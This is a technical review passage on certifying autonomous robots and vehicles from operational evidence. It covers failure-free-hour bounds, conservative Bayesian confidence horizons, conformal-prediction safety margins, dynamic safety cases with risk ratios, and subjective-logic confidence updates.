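If every bearing failure were dangerous, only the last row would fit the robot's budget for a one-hour certificate. The predicted average is 50 hours in all three rows, so a certificate cannot rest on the average alone. Early failures matter most but are also the rarest. Engineers would have to run tens of thousands of bearings to failure to measure a 1 in 10,000 chance directly, so they usually assume a shape for the distribution, and the estimate depends heavily on that assumption.

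### What failure-free hours can support

A record of operation can also supply a rate, even if nothing has gone wrong. If the true rate is $\lambda$, the chance of $T$ hours without a failure is $e^{-\lambda T}$. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on the rate:

$$\lambda = \frac{\ln 20}{T} \approx \frac{3}{T}$$

To support a rate of 0.0001 per hour, the robot would have to run for 30,000 hours without a dangerous failure, or nearly three and a half years of continuous work. Driverless cars would need much more testing. Strigini (2021) cites a calculation by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that it would take 275 million miles of test driving to show with 95% confidence that a driverless car matches the fatality rate of human drivers. A hundred cars driving non-stop at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

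The 95% in this calculation means that a system with a failure rate above the bound would have had at least a 95% chance of failing during the test. It is not the probability that the rate is below the bound. Bayesian statistics can give that probability, but it needs a prior, a statement of what people believed about the rate before the test. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, warn that the two kinds of confidence have "radically different meanings", although people base decisions on both. A certificate that includes a confidence level should specify which kind it is.

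### From past safety to future safety

Few experts could defend a full prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. In conservative Bayesian inference, they state just one belief that they can justify, and the most pessimistic conclusion consistent with it is then calculated. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, use this method to work out how much longer a system may operate within a chosen risk, a period they call the confidence horizon.

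In the simplest version, the belief is a probability $P$ that the system has no dangerous design faults at all. If it does have faults, it has some unknown chance $q$ of a mishap on each demand, such as a trip or an hour of work. After $T_{\text{past}}$ demands without a mishap, the probability of $T_{\text{fut}}$ more is at least

$$\min_{q}\; \frac{P + (1-P)(1-q)^{T_{\text{past}}+T_{\text{fut}}}}{P + (1-P)(1-q)^{T_{\text{past}}}}$$

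The worst $q$ is an intermediate value, where a fault is just rare enough not to have appeared yet. A system with a large $q$ would probably have failed already, and one with a tiny $q$ will probably not fail soon.

Suppose the robot's software has run for 1,000 hours without a mishap and engineers are 90% confident that it has no dangerous faults. It then has at least a 94% probability of running for another 5,000 hours without a mishap. This bound depends on the ratio of future to past operating time, so the same table applies to new and old robots.

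| Future operation, relative to past | $P$ needed for 95% confidence | $P$ needed for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times as long | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 5 times as long | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Equally long | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| One fifth as long | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| One twenty-fifth as long | 0.07 | 0.53 |

The record adds almost nothing to what engineers already believed about a very long future, but it adds a great deal about a short one, which suits expiring certificates. Under the formula, about 390 mishap-free hours bring the chance of a mishap in the next hour down to 1 in 10,000 if $P$ is 0.9, and about 2,800 hours do so if $P$ is 0.5. Both figures are far below the 30,000 hours in the classical calculation, but they support a weaker claim, which covers only the next hour and depends on a prior belief that the classical calculation does not use.

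Bishop and colleagues apply the method only to design faults, so the risk from worn parts must be added. After 1,000 mishap-free hours with $P$ at 0.9, the worst-case risk from software in the next hour is about 0.00004. If dangerous thruster failures occur at a rate of 0.0001 per hour, including the software risk shortens the certificate from 60 minutes to about 43.

A growing fleet uses up its horizon faster. If 95% confidence extends to five times past operation, a fleet of constant size earns ten more months from its first two. If vehicles join at a steady rate, total operation grows with the square of time, and the horizon in calendar time is

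$$t_{\text{hor}} = \left(\sqrt{k+1} - 1\right) t_{\text{past}}$$

where $k$ is the ratio of future to past operation. With $k = 5$, one mishap-free year supports about 17 more months instead of five years. In one of the paper's invented fleets, five vehicles run for two years and then ten more join each month. The horizon drops from ten years to 10 months when production starts. Adding only three a month for the first year limits the drop to 15.4 months.

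### The premises behind the horizon

The first premise, a substantial prior chance that the system has no dangerous faults, is plausible for a very simple safety monitor, perhaps one as small as the 82-line monitor in Certified Control. Bishop and colleagues do not expect it to hold for a car's complex, machine-learned driving functions, so for those they propose a prior belief that the failure probability is below some small bound. This works in much the same way for short periods, but the calculation can never show that the system is safer than the bound, however long it runs without a mishap.

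The method also assumes that the system and its use stay the same and that past demands are representative of future ones, so summer operation does not show what will happen in winter. In this version, a single mishap removes all confidence, which is reasonable for a system that should never have one early in its life.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) relaxes the requirement that conditions stay the same. In its example, a vehicle moves from an area where 14% of scenarios are adverse to one where 9% are. After 200 failure-free scenarios in the new area, the conservative confidence in the vehicle is 0.844 with no earlier record and about 0.899 with 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old area. More old evidence would hardly raise it further, because the old area might still not be a fair guide to the new one. An issuer could treat a robot's record on one platform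 the same way when the robot moves to another.

Failure-free tests may also be so similar that they provide less evidence than the same number of independent tests. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that, when an assessor allows for this, a long failure-free record can eventually reduce conservative confidence. This does not happen if the software has a real chance of being fault-free, as in the paper's example of a nuclear reactor's protection system.

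### Doubt about the safety argument

A certificate's own reasoning may be wrong, for example because a hazard analysis missed something. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, put this into a short formula for the risk on the next demand:

$$p_L\, q_L + (1 - p_L)\, q_H$$

Here $q_L$ is the claimed risk, $p_L$ is the probability that the claim is true, and $q_H$ is the worst plausible risk if it is false. With a claimed risk of one in a billion, 99% confidence in the claim and a worst case of one in a thousand, the result is about one in 100,000. That is 10,000 times the claimed risk, and nearly all of it comes from the 1% chance that the claim is false.

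The same doubt can halve the duration of the robot's certificate. Suppose the issuer is 99% sure of the argument for 0.0001 dangerous failures per hour, and the rate could be 0.01 per hour if the argument is wrong. The combined rate is about 0.0002 per hour, so the budget lasts 30 minutes instead of an hour. Proving a lower rate with the same 99% confidence could extend this to an hour at most. Reducing the doubt or the worst-case rate would help more.

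A backup claim limits the risk if a certificate's main safety argument is wrong. In *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini (2025) imagines that 90% of new airliner models have an accident risk of at most 1 in 10 million per flight and the other 10% have a risk of 1 in 100. A passenger who doesn't know which kind of model they are on faces a risk of about 1 in 1,000. If separate evidence showed that even the bad models had a risk of at most 1 in 10,000, the passenger's risk would fall to about 1 in 100,000. An issuer could include such evidence in a certificate, even though it would be redundant if the main argument were certain.

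### Setting a margin from calibration runs

Rates describe a whole system, but an issuer may also want to know whether the present dive is heading for trouble. Conformal prediction uses past prediction errors to decide how large a safety margin a prediction needs. Lindemann, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification*, apply it to software that predicts a machine's next $H$ time steps. For the inspection robot, it could work like this:

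1. Engineers record 99 calibration dives, which they keep separate from the data used to train the prediction software.
2. At the same point in each dive, the software predicts how close the robot will come to the leg during the next $H$ steps. Engineers subtract the true closest distance, so a positive error means the prediction was too optimistic.
3. They sort the 99 errors and take the 95th smallest, say 0.8 metres.
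4. On a new dive, the robot may continue only if its predicted closest distance exceeds the safety limit by more than 0.8 metres.

With $K$ calibration runs and an allowed failure probability of $\delta$, engineers take the error ranked

$$p = \lceil (K+1)(1-\delta) \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. The argument is simple. If the new dive is like the others, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 95% chance of being no larger than the 95th smallest calibration error. The prediction software can be a neural network that nobody understands, and if it predicts badly, the margin just becomes larger.

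A dive is "like the others" if the dives are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have happened is equally likely. Calibrating in clear water and then diving in murky water breaks this condition, as does a thruster that weakens with every dive.

Lindemann and colleagues tested the method on a simulated F-16 that had to stay above 750 metres for the next two seconds. They used 5,680 calibration runs and allowed a 5% failure probability. The error stayed within the margin in 96 of 100 test flights, and every flight the monitor cleared stayed above the limit. In a driving simulator, with 200 calibration runs, the error stayed within the margin in 95 of 100 tests for each of two steering controllers. With one controller, a car the monitor had cleared strayed too far from the centre of its lane.

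These failure probabilities are far above the robot's budget. The method needs at least $1/\delta - 1$ calibration runs to give a finite margin at failure probability $\delta$, which is 19 runs for 5% but 9,999 for 1 in 10,000. A second version sets a separate margin for each time step, so it can show when and why trouble is likely. But it divides the failure probability among all the steps, so 200 steps require at least 3,999 runs for an overall 5%.

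The runs used for calibration determine whether the guarantee limits missed violations or false alarms. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (Feldman, Harp and colleagues, 2025) calibrates on unsafe simulated flights, so its guarantee limits how often the monitor misses a coming violation. The monitor is designed to alert the pilot a quarter of a second ahead, which leaves very little time to react. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) calibrates a robot monitor on successful runs, which limits false alarms. That keeps the robot working, but it does not limit how many failures the monitor misses, so the guarantee cannot support a safety claim alone.

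A limit on missed violations gives a risk per dive only when combined with how often dives would become unsafe. If 1 dive in 100 would become unsafe and the monitor misses 2% of those, 2 dives in 10,000 end in an unannounced violation, which is twice the robot's risk budget.

### When conditions drift

Engineers can allow for changing conditions by assuming a limit on the change and enlarging the margin to match. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) does this for aircraft and drone swarms. One of its measures of change is total variation distance, the most that any event's probability differs between the old and new conditions. If this distance is at most $\varepsilon$, engineers can aim for a success rate of $1 - \delta + \varepsilon$ in the old conditions and still get at least $1 - \delta$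 in the new ones.

In a simulated F-16 example, the altitude readings varied slightly more in use than in calibration. The team wanted 80% reliability and allowed for a distance of 0.142 between the two conditions, so it calibrated the margin for about 94%. Unlike the ordinary margin, the adjusted one reached 80% in the new conditions. No finite margin can guarantee 95% reliability with the same allowance, because it would have to be right more than 100% of the time in the calibration conditions. Guaranteeing a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would require a distance of less than 0.0001, and confirming that the sea has changed so little would take an enormous amount of data.

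Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès (2021) introduced in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, makes no assumption about how conditions change. It adjusts the margin $m$ after every prediction:

$$m_{t+1} = m_t + \eta\,(e_t - \alpha)$$

Here $e_t$ is 1 if the last error exceeded the margin and 0 otherwise, $\alpha$ is the target miss rate, and $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment. With a 10% target and $\eta$ at 1 metre, the margin grows by 90 centimetres after a miss and shrinks by 10 centimetres after a success. Nine successes offset one miss, so the long-run miss rate settles at 10% regardless of sea conditions.

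The guarantee covers only the average over many predictions, so misses can cluster. If errors range from 0 to 5 metres and $\eta$ is 0.5, the number of misses can exceed its target by up to 11. That hardly matters over 10,000 predictions, but 11 misses in a row during one dive could wreck the robot. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) speeds up the response to change, but its guarantee still covers only the long-run average.

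Enforcing the average tightly can make individual predictions less reliable. A perfect margin with a 10% target would produce about 1,000 misses in 10,000 predictions, give or take 30 by chance. An algorithm that must keep the count closer to 1,000 than that has to correct for chance, for instance by cutting the margin after a run with few misses although nothing has changed. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, prove that reliability at individual moments must suffer if the permitted deviation from the target count grows more slowly than the square root of the number of predictions. If it grows at least that fast, an algorithm can meet the long-run target and still do about as well at each moment as ordinary conformal prediction does in stable conditions.

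The standard adjustment is also the same size after a near miss as after a wreck. *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments* (Wu, Ong and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that enlarges the margin more after a more harmful violation and limits both the frequency of violations and their average harm. The method still reacts to a serious violation only after one has occurred.

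### Confidence that a proof still applies

The reachable-set proofs for cars hold only while their assumptions are true, and a machine often cannot observe those directly. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, in *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, propose estimating the probability that they hold. Their example is an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline along the sea floor. A proof shows that it will neither hit an obstacle nor lose the pipeline, on assumptions that include these six:

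- $A_1$: it is in a state that the proof covers;
- $A_2$: it responds to commands as the model predicts;
- $A_3$: it measures the distance to an obstacle accurately enough;
- $A_4$: it measures its position relative to the pipeline accurately enough;
- $A_5$: it does not miss obstacles;
- $A_6$: it does not report obstacles that are not there.

Not all of them matter at once. If the vehicle has detected no obstacle, $A_3$ and $A_6$ are irrelevant, and if it has detected one, $A_5$ is. With $D$ for "obstacle detected", the proof applies when

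$$(\neg D \land A_1 \land A_2 \land A_4 \land A_5) \;\lor\; (D \land A_1 \land A_2 \land A_3 \land A_4 \land A_6)$$

(The paper's printed formula swaps $A_5$ and $A_6$, which contradicts its explanation.) Leaving out irrelevant assumptions avoids needless alarms. The resulting probability is a lower bound on the chance that the vehicle is safe, because a broken assumption does not always lead to an accident.

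*Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (2021) presents and tests a version with two monitors. Each monitor reports a probability that its assumption holds. It is first calibrated so that, for example, the assumption holds in about 80% of the cases where the monitor reports 80%. The simplest way to combine the two probabilities is to multiply them, so reports of 0.95 and 0.90 give a combined confidence of 0.855.

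Multiplying the probabilities that each assumption holds is exact only if the assumptions fail independently. When the proof needs both, a shared cause of failure makes the product too low, which is the safer error. With backup sensors, where only one has to work, a shared cause makes the estimate too high. If two sonars each work with probability 0.9, the chance that at least one works is 0.99 if they fail independently, but only 0.9 if they always fail together, as when murky water disables both.

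The team tested the method on the underwater vehicle and on a simple simulated car that has to climb a hill. The table shows the average gap between the reported confidence and how often the system was safe.

| Monitor | Hill-climbing car | Underwater vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| First monitor alone | 0.285 | 0.111 |
| Second monitor alone | 0.241 | 0.239 |
| Product of the two | 0.129 | 0.107 |

Combining the monitors helped a lot in the first case but hardly at all in the second, where one monitor was already fairly good. In the worst confidence band, the product still overstated safety by about 18 percentage points in both cases. Squaring the product removed the overstatement for the underwater vehicle on average, but the average gap rose to 0.239 because the monitor now understated safety.

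The method is useful for deciding when to revoke or narrow a certificate, but errors of this size are far too large for a risk budget, which has to distinguish 99.99% from 99.9%. The estimate also covers the assumptions only up to the present, and Ruchkin and colleagues leave open how to extend it into the future.

### One dive and the average dive

A failure rate that is correct on average can be badly wrong for a particular dive. Suppose the robot spends 90% of its hours in clear water, with 0.00001 dangerous failures per hour, and 10% in murky water, with 0.00091. The average is 0.0001 per hour, which would justify a 60-minute certificate. In murky water, however, the robot reaches the same risk in less than 7 minutes. An issuer that knows the water is murky should therefore use the murky-water rate instead of the average.

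*CUBICS* (2026) estimates a separate failure probability for each kind of situation, so each estimate needs its own data. Under the 3/T rule, a given failure rate takes the same number of hours to support whether it covers only murky water or all conditions. The robot accumulates murky-water hours only a tenth as fast as total hours. Dividing situations more finely makes the claim more relevant to the present dive but leaves less evidence for it. A certificate should therefore state which group of dives its figure describes.

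Conformal prediction has a similar weakness. The supervisor on the support ship acts only on clearances and so needs to know how often a clearance is wrong, but Lindemann and colleagues state that their guarantee is an average over possible test runs and calibration sets. A 5% failure probability allows about 50 bad predictions in 1,000 dives. If the monitor clears only 200 of those dives, all 50 could be among them, and a quarter of the clearances would be false.

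### The cost of renewing all day

A robot that works around the clock on ten-minute certificates needs 144 of them a day. If each has a 0.001 chance of being false, independently of the others, the chance of at least one false certificate in a day is

$$1 - 0.999^{144} \approx 0.13$$

If a robot issues a certificate every 10 minutes and each is 99.9% reliable, it has a 13% chance of issuing at least one false certificate on any given day, and will issue about 53 a year. A false certificate does not always lead to an accident, but the robot would be working without valid permission. To keep the daily chance of a false certificate at 1 in 10,000, each certificate could have only about a 1 in 1.4 million chance of being false.

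The errors may not be independent. If a miscalibrated current meter caused all of them, most days would have no false certificates and a few days would have 144. The average would be the same, but renewal would give no protection on those few days, since every new certificate would contain the same error.

Whether shorter certificates help depends on the source of the errors. Halving the validity period halves the risk that a thruster fails during it, but the daily total stays the same because twice as many certificates are issued. If the errors come from the check at the start, more checks raise the daily risk. With 30-second certificates and the same 0.001 chance of error in each check, the chance of at least one false certificate in a day would be 94%.

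Retrying a failed check makes a false pass more likely. Suppose random noise gives a faulty thruster a 5% chance of passing each test. If the robot repeats the test until it passes, the faulty thruster has a 64% chance of passing within 20 attempts. The issuer should count every attempt and, after a failure, require a different kind of evidence, such as a camera inspection of the thruster.

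## Simulations, vehicle tests and user studies of claims revised during operation

A dynamic safety case is a safety case whose claims can change with new measurements. Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and Ibrahim Habli proposed the idea in 2015. Suppose a safety case claims that an inspection robot's thrusters fail less than once in 1,000 hours. Ordinarily, that figure comes from tests before delivery and does not change. With a dynamic safety case, the operator keeps counting failures at sea, and the claim weakens if they become more common.

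Denney, Menzies and Pai (2023), in *Dynamic Assurance Cases*, separate updates during a mission from updates between missions. An update during a mission can revoke or narrow the certificate in force, so software must be able to compute it. An update between missions changes the evidence behind every later certificate, and people have time to review it. They also hold that the written argument should rarely change, because an argument that needs changing after operation was invalid to begin with. That seems too strict, since an argument about a new thruster can be sound when written and stop applying once the thruster wears.

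### Keeping an aircraft near the centreline

Much of this work uses the example of an uncrewed aircraft that steers itself along a runway. A camera on the wing sends images to a neural network, which estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading error, and a conventional controller then steers. In *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020) wanted a running estimate of the probability that the aircraft was actually within 2 metres of the centreline. They called this an assurance measure.

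The network could not supply that probability because it gives a single distance, however unfamiliar the image is. The team therefore built a second, simpler model, a dynamic Bayesian network, which links variables by probabilities and repeats those links at each time step. It divides the runway into nine strips, seven of them within 2 metres of the centreline. At each step it estimates the probability that the aircraft is in each strip, using the previous position, the neural network's outputs, the current image and a detector for unusual images. The assurance measure is the sum of the probabilities for the seven inner strips.

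The model also predicted six steps ahead, each 0.33 seconds long. The team based this horizon of about 2 seconds on how long the aircraft would take to leave the runway after crossing the 2-metre line. If the estimated probability of being outside that line reached 30%, the claim no longer held. The system translated the measure into a command to continue, slow down or stop. These commands correspond to keeping a certificate, narrowing it or falling back.

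The team tested the model in a flight simulator with two versions of the neural network, trained in different light and weather. In the table, "violations caught" is the share of positions beyond 2 metres that each method flagged, and "safe positions passed" is the share of positions within 2 metres that it accepted.

| Test conditions | Neural network: violations caught | Neural network: safe positions passed | Bayesian model: violations caught | Bayesian model: safe positions passed |
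|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version, clear, 07:30 | 95% | 85% | 100% | 100% |
| First version, clear, 10:15 | 87% | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| First version, overcast, 07:30 | 85% | 87% | 100% | 100% |
| Second version, overcast, 12:15 | 1% | 100% | 99% | 80% |
| Second version, clear, 11:45 | 20% | 100% | 80% | 98% |

The fourth row best supports having a separate assurance measure. Under an overcast midday sky, the neural network missed nearly every violation, while the Bayesian model caught nearly all of them but rejected a fifth of the safe positions. In the last row, though, the Bayesian model also missed one violation in five. The perfect scores call for some caution because the test conditions, though new to the model, came from the same simulator as the roughly 37,000 images used to build it.

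The 30% threshold was an engineering judgement, a compromise between running off the runway and stopping too often. Asaadi and colleagues chose a form of model that spreads probability evenly over all nine strips when the inputs are unlike its data. This puts only 2/9 of the probability, or 22%, outside the 2-metre lines, which is below the threshold. Complete ignorance of the aircraft's position would therefore count as sufficient assurance, unless a separate rule stopped the aircraft whenever the model had too little relevant data.

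*Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Based Aircraft Taxiing* (2020) describes a demonstration that year of an architecture combining several technologies. The architecture was meant to keep a taxiing aircraft safe even though existing methods could not verify or certify the learned software. By 2023, Denney and colleagues were showing runs with harder scenes, including a runway intersection with no centreline, shadows and obscured markings. Their display put the forecast position, the probability of a violation, any anomaly warning and the chosen action side by side, so an observer could see why the aircraft had slowed or stopped.

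### Revising the risk between missions

The same group's between-mission updates start with simple counting. Suppose an event, such as obscured runway markings, occurred in 5 of 100 test missions. In the next 40 missions, engineers would expect 40 × 0.05 = 2 more. If they see two or fewer, the estimate stays at 5%. If they see five, it rises to

$$\frac{5 + 5}{100 + 40} = 7.1\%$$

and the number expected in the following 40 missions rises to about 3. The weakness is in that last step. A system that slowly gets worse also earns itself a larger allowance, and could go on meeting expectations for a long time.

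*Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) compares each new risk estimate with the risk that the regulator originally approved, and calls the result the risk ratio. Denney and Pai are concerned about "practical drift", in which operators gradually relax safeguards to improve performance. Because nothing bad happens, nobody notices that the safety margin is shrinking. They compare this to drivers keeping up with traffic that is over the speed limit.

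To catch drift, they attach *safety indicators* to the claims and safeguards in the safety case. An indicator consists of something to count, a threshold, and the amount of operation over which to count it. For a safeguard that disengages the neural network when its estimates go wrong, the indicator is at most 2 failures in 10 taxi runs. Their example, with illustrative numbers, runs as follows:

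1. Before deployment, the safeguard works in 24 of 32 flight tests, so its estimated reliability is 75%.
2. To get aircraft off the runway sooner, operators let the aircraft stray further before disengaging the network. Judged by the original requirement, the safeguard then fails in 4 of 10 taxi runs.
3. Adding the new counts to the old gives (24 + 6) / (32 + 10), or 71%. The estimated frequency of obscured markings also rises, from 5% to 6.7%.
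4. The estimated chance of leaving the side of the runway rises from 16 to 24 in a million. It stays in the "low" category, but the risk ratio is 1.49.
5. Operators then delay emergency braking as well. The estimate reaches 240 in a million, or 15 times the baseline, and exceeds the permitted level even if no aircraft has yet left the runway.

In step 2, the engineers must keep counting failures by the original requirement. If they loosened the definition of a failure along with the practice, the record would no longer show the drift.

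The example also shows how such counts can easily become inconsistent. In step 3, all ten runs are counted as tests of the safeguard, but only the four failures are counted as times when the markings were obscured. If the safeguard wasn't needed in the other six runs, it failed all four times it was needed, and its estimated reliability is 24/36, or 67%. If it was needed in those runs, the markings were obscured ten times, not four. An issuer should therefore record every time a safeguard is needed, including when it works.

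The risk ratio is easy to convert into a validity period. If risk accumulates evenly over time and the risk budget is fixed, a ratio of 1.49 would cut a 60-minute certificate to 40 minutes, and a ratio of 15 would cut it to 4 minutes. In the second case, Denney and colleagues would stop operation instead of shortening the certificate, because their decision rules call for stopping when the revised risk exceeds the target.

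### A rover that reports to the ground

In *Dynamic Assurance of Autonomous Systems through Ground Control Software*, Sljivo, Mavridou and colleagues tried part of this on one of a group of physical mapping rovers at NASA's Ames Research Center. Engineers wrote safety requirements in a restricted form of English, and software turned them into monitors that ran on the rover and reported to a ground control screen. One requirement was that if the quality of the rover's position signal became critical, it must improve within a second.

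In a small test, the team left the rover on a table for a minute, moved it about, took it off the table and put it back. The count of impossible position changes rose when the position and speed estimates became unreasonable, as it should have. The rover broke the signal-quality requirement only during start-up.

Sljivo and colleagues' safety case initially assumed that each of two safeguards would catch 99% of large position errors. A safeguard's count leaves out the errors it misses, so the team would need an independent record of the rover's position, or deliberately injected errors, to confirm that figure. For now, the live figures go only to the ground control screen, and they leave feeding them directly into the safety case to future work.

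### Belief, disbelief and uncertainty

The 2023 design by Denney and colleagues uses live data to colour each claim in the argument green, orange or red. A claim is green only if all its supporting claims are green. Under a strict rule, one red supporting claim turns the main claim red. Under a permissive rule, the main claim turns red only when none of its supporting claims is green. A certificate that needs all its supporting claims should use the strict rule.

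Three colours cannot show how much evidence lies behind a claim, and neither can a single probability, as the 22% in the taxiing example shows. Subjective logic keeps the two apart. It describes an opinion about a claim with three numbers that add up to 1: belief that the claim is true, disbelief, and uncertainty. With $r$ observations in favour and $s$ against, they are

$$b = \frac{r}{r+s+W} \qquad d = \frac{s}{r+s+W} \qquad u = \frac{W}{r+s+W}$$

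where $W$ is a constant, usually 2, that sets how quickly evidence reduces uncertainty. One success and one failure give an uncertainty of 0.5, while 500 of each give 0.002. Both records suggest a probability of 50%, but only the second is a good reason to believe it.

Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, use subjective logic opinions for software that detects traffic cones at motorway roadworks. In tests before deployment, the detector found 2,334 of 2,440 cones, or 95.66%. This gives a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of 0.001. Herd and Heinemann then added uncertainty by hand because the test images might not represent the road well.

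During operation, a monitor checks each camera frame and records a violation if the detector misses at least half of the cones within a set distance. It groups the frames into windows of ten and forms an opinion about each window. The claim's opinion $\omega_c$ is then updated with the window's opinion $\omega_{\text{SPI}}$ (SPI stands for safety performance indicator):

$$\omega_c' = \neg\,\omega_{\text{SPI}} \boxtimes \left(\omega_c \oplus \omega_{\text{SPI}}\right)$$

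The operation in brackets, cumulative fusion, adds the window's evidence to the earlier evidence. The symbol $\neg$ swaps the window's belief and disbelief. The penalty operation $\boxtimes$ moves some of the belief in the claim to disbelief, in proportion to the violations, and leaves uncertainty unchanged.

### One update in numbers

Suppose the claim starts with 46 observations in its favour and 2 against. The belief in it is then 46/50, or 0.92. If the next ten frames are clean, the belief rises slightly to 56/60, or 0.933, and no penalty applies.

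Now suppose that three of the ten frames contain violations. Adding the counts gives 53 observations in favour and 5 against, and a belief of 53/60, or 0.883. The window's own disbelief is 3/12, or 0.25. Herd and Heinemann take the penalty from earlier work and describe its effect in words. The simplest formula with that effect moves a fraction of the belief equal to the window's disbelief:

$$0.25 \times 0.883 = 0.221$$

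This leaves a belief of 0.663.

| | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the window | 0.920 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Ten clean frames | 0.933 | 0.033 | 0.033 |
| Three violations, counts only | 0.883 | 0.083 | 0.033 |
| Three violations, with the penalty | 0.663 | 0.304 | 0.033 |

With this formula, the claim needs 20 clean windows to get back to its starting belief. With counting alone it would need three.

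### The simulated roadworks

Herd and Heinemann ran the cone detector in a driving simulator. In one scene the detector missed several cones, probably because some cones blocked its view of others. Belief in the claim fell with the indicator and then recovered slowly. By the end of the scene, both uncertainty and belief were lower than at the start, because the system had collected more evidence about the detector and that evidence was unfavorable.

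The rule gave the expected results in three further scenarios. Repeated violations made an uncertain but favourable opinion more certain and less favourable. A stretch without violations raised belief. A short night-time drive left much uncertainty because it supplied little evidence. These runs demonstrate the mechanism reasonably well, but they did not test whether a lower belief predicts accidents or whether acting on it would prevent any.

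The indicator is rather easy to satisfy. Evidence from before deployment indicated that the detector finds about 96% of cones, yet a frame in which it misses 40% of them still counts in the claim's favour. A frame with no cones also counts in its favour, so driving on an empty road would steadily raise belief in the detector. For a certificate, frames without cones should not count as evidence, and the threshold should match the performance stated in the claim.

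Two conditions would be harder to meet on a real road. Every cone's position is known in the simulator, but a car has no record of the cones it missed, as with Hawkins and Ryan Conmy's undetected pedestrians. The method also treats successive windows as independent evidence, although neighbouring windows may contain the same cones in the same light.

### Fast response or exact probability

Herd and Heinemann chose the penalty knowing that it departs from Bayesian updating, the standard way to revise a probability. They regard a violation as an urgent warning, and the absence of violations as weak evidence that builds up slowly. They wanted a faster response than adding up the counts would give, because a long good record would outweigh signs that the detector had just gone wrong. After the detector's full record of 2,440 test results, three violations in ten frames would lower belief only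 from 0.956 to 0.955.

The penalty solves this problem, but it removes a fraction of all the belief, so a claim with a longer record loses more accumulated evidence. Under the simple formula, a detector with the full test record and no added uncertainty would fall to a belief of 0.72 after the same window and need about 1,300 clean windows to recover, while a claim with a short record would recover within 20. There seems to be no good reason for a thoroughly tested detector to take so much longer to regain trust.

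The penalised belief is also no longer a probability. A value of 0.663 does not mean that the claim is true about two thirds of the time, as it roughly would with a calibrated monitor, so an issuer could not enter it in a risk budget. It works better as an alarm, so the best arrangement is probably to set the validity period from a conventional estimate and use the penalised belief to trigger revocation or narrowing.

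Herd and Heinemann suggest acting only when a drop in confidence persists, to avoid switching back and forth. Waiting gives up some of the speed that justified the penalty. A robot next to a platform leg would be safer if it narrowed its certificate at the first drop and waited only before restoring it.

They also mention letting uncertainty grow when no fresh evidence arrives, which would give a certificate a natural expiry time. Suppose the issuer halves the weight of the evidence every ten minutes. A claim with 58 observations starts with an uncertainty of 2/60, or 0.033. If the issuer tolerates at most 0.1, the certificate expires after about 17 minutes, when the 58 observations carry the weight of only 18. The issuer would still have to justify the ten-minute half-life, ideally from how quickly conditions change.

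### From one claim to the whole argument

A certificate depends on many claims, so a change in one has to carry through to the others. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) assigns an operation to every link in a safety argument. The method multiplies opinions when a conclusion needs several independent claims, and adds evidence when independent sources support the same claim. It also assigns an opinion to each step of reasoning, because true evidence may still fail to establish the conclusion.

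With no uncertainty, the calculation for a single step is a weighted average, like Bishop and colleagues' formula for a doubtful safety argument. Suppose the car passes roadworks safely with probability 0.95 if the cone detector performs as claimed and 0.2 if it does not. When confidence in the detector falls from 0.9 to 0.7, confidence in safe passage falls from 0.875 to 0.725.

Herd and colleagues offer two ways to handle an assumption. The argument can carry it upward unchanged, so that the top claim reads "safe, provided the road is dry", which suits a relying party that can check the road. For a party that cannot, the calculation can instead include the chance that the road is wet and produce an unconditional figure. That chance must not be counted again further up the argument, and the certificate should still list the assumption because the figure alone does not show it.

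### Range checks on an underwater vehicle

In *ACCESS*, Wei, Foster and colleagues (2024) built a machine-readable safety case for an autonomous underwater vehicle. One claim is that the vehicle switches to a cautious mode and slows to 0.1 metres per second when it senses a close obstacle. This claim depends on the obstacle sensor, so the safety case includes a live check of the sensor's readings.

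Every 50 milliseconds, software tests whether six values are within range. For example, an obstacle's depth must be between 0 and 10 metres below the surface, and its relative distance along each horizontal axis must be no more than 50. If any value is out of range, that part of the safety case becomes invalid, and the vehicle could then halt. Wei and colleagues ran the check on simulated readings because the vehicle was not ready for sea trials.

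The check would catch a sensor that reports an obstacle 400 metres in the air, but not one that places a nearby obstacle 30 metres away. It also ignores the timestamp stored with each reading. If the sensor stopped sending, its last values would stay in the model and continue to pass. The model's initial values, all zeros, would also pass. A limit on the age of the readings would fix this.

Speed is another obstacle. In a separate test, the team's software took 0.1 seconds to evaluate 109 model elements and 4.1 seconds to evaluate 5,689. Both times exceed 50 milliseconds, so a vehicle with a large safety case would have to recheck only the parts that a new reading affects.

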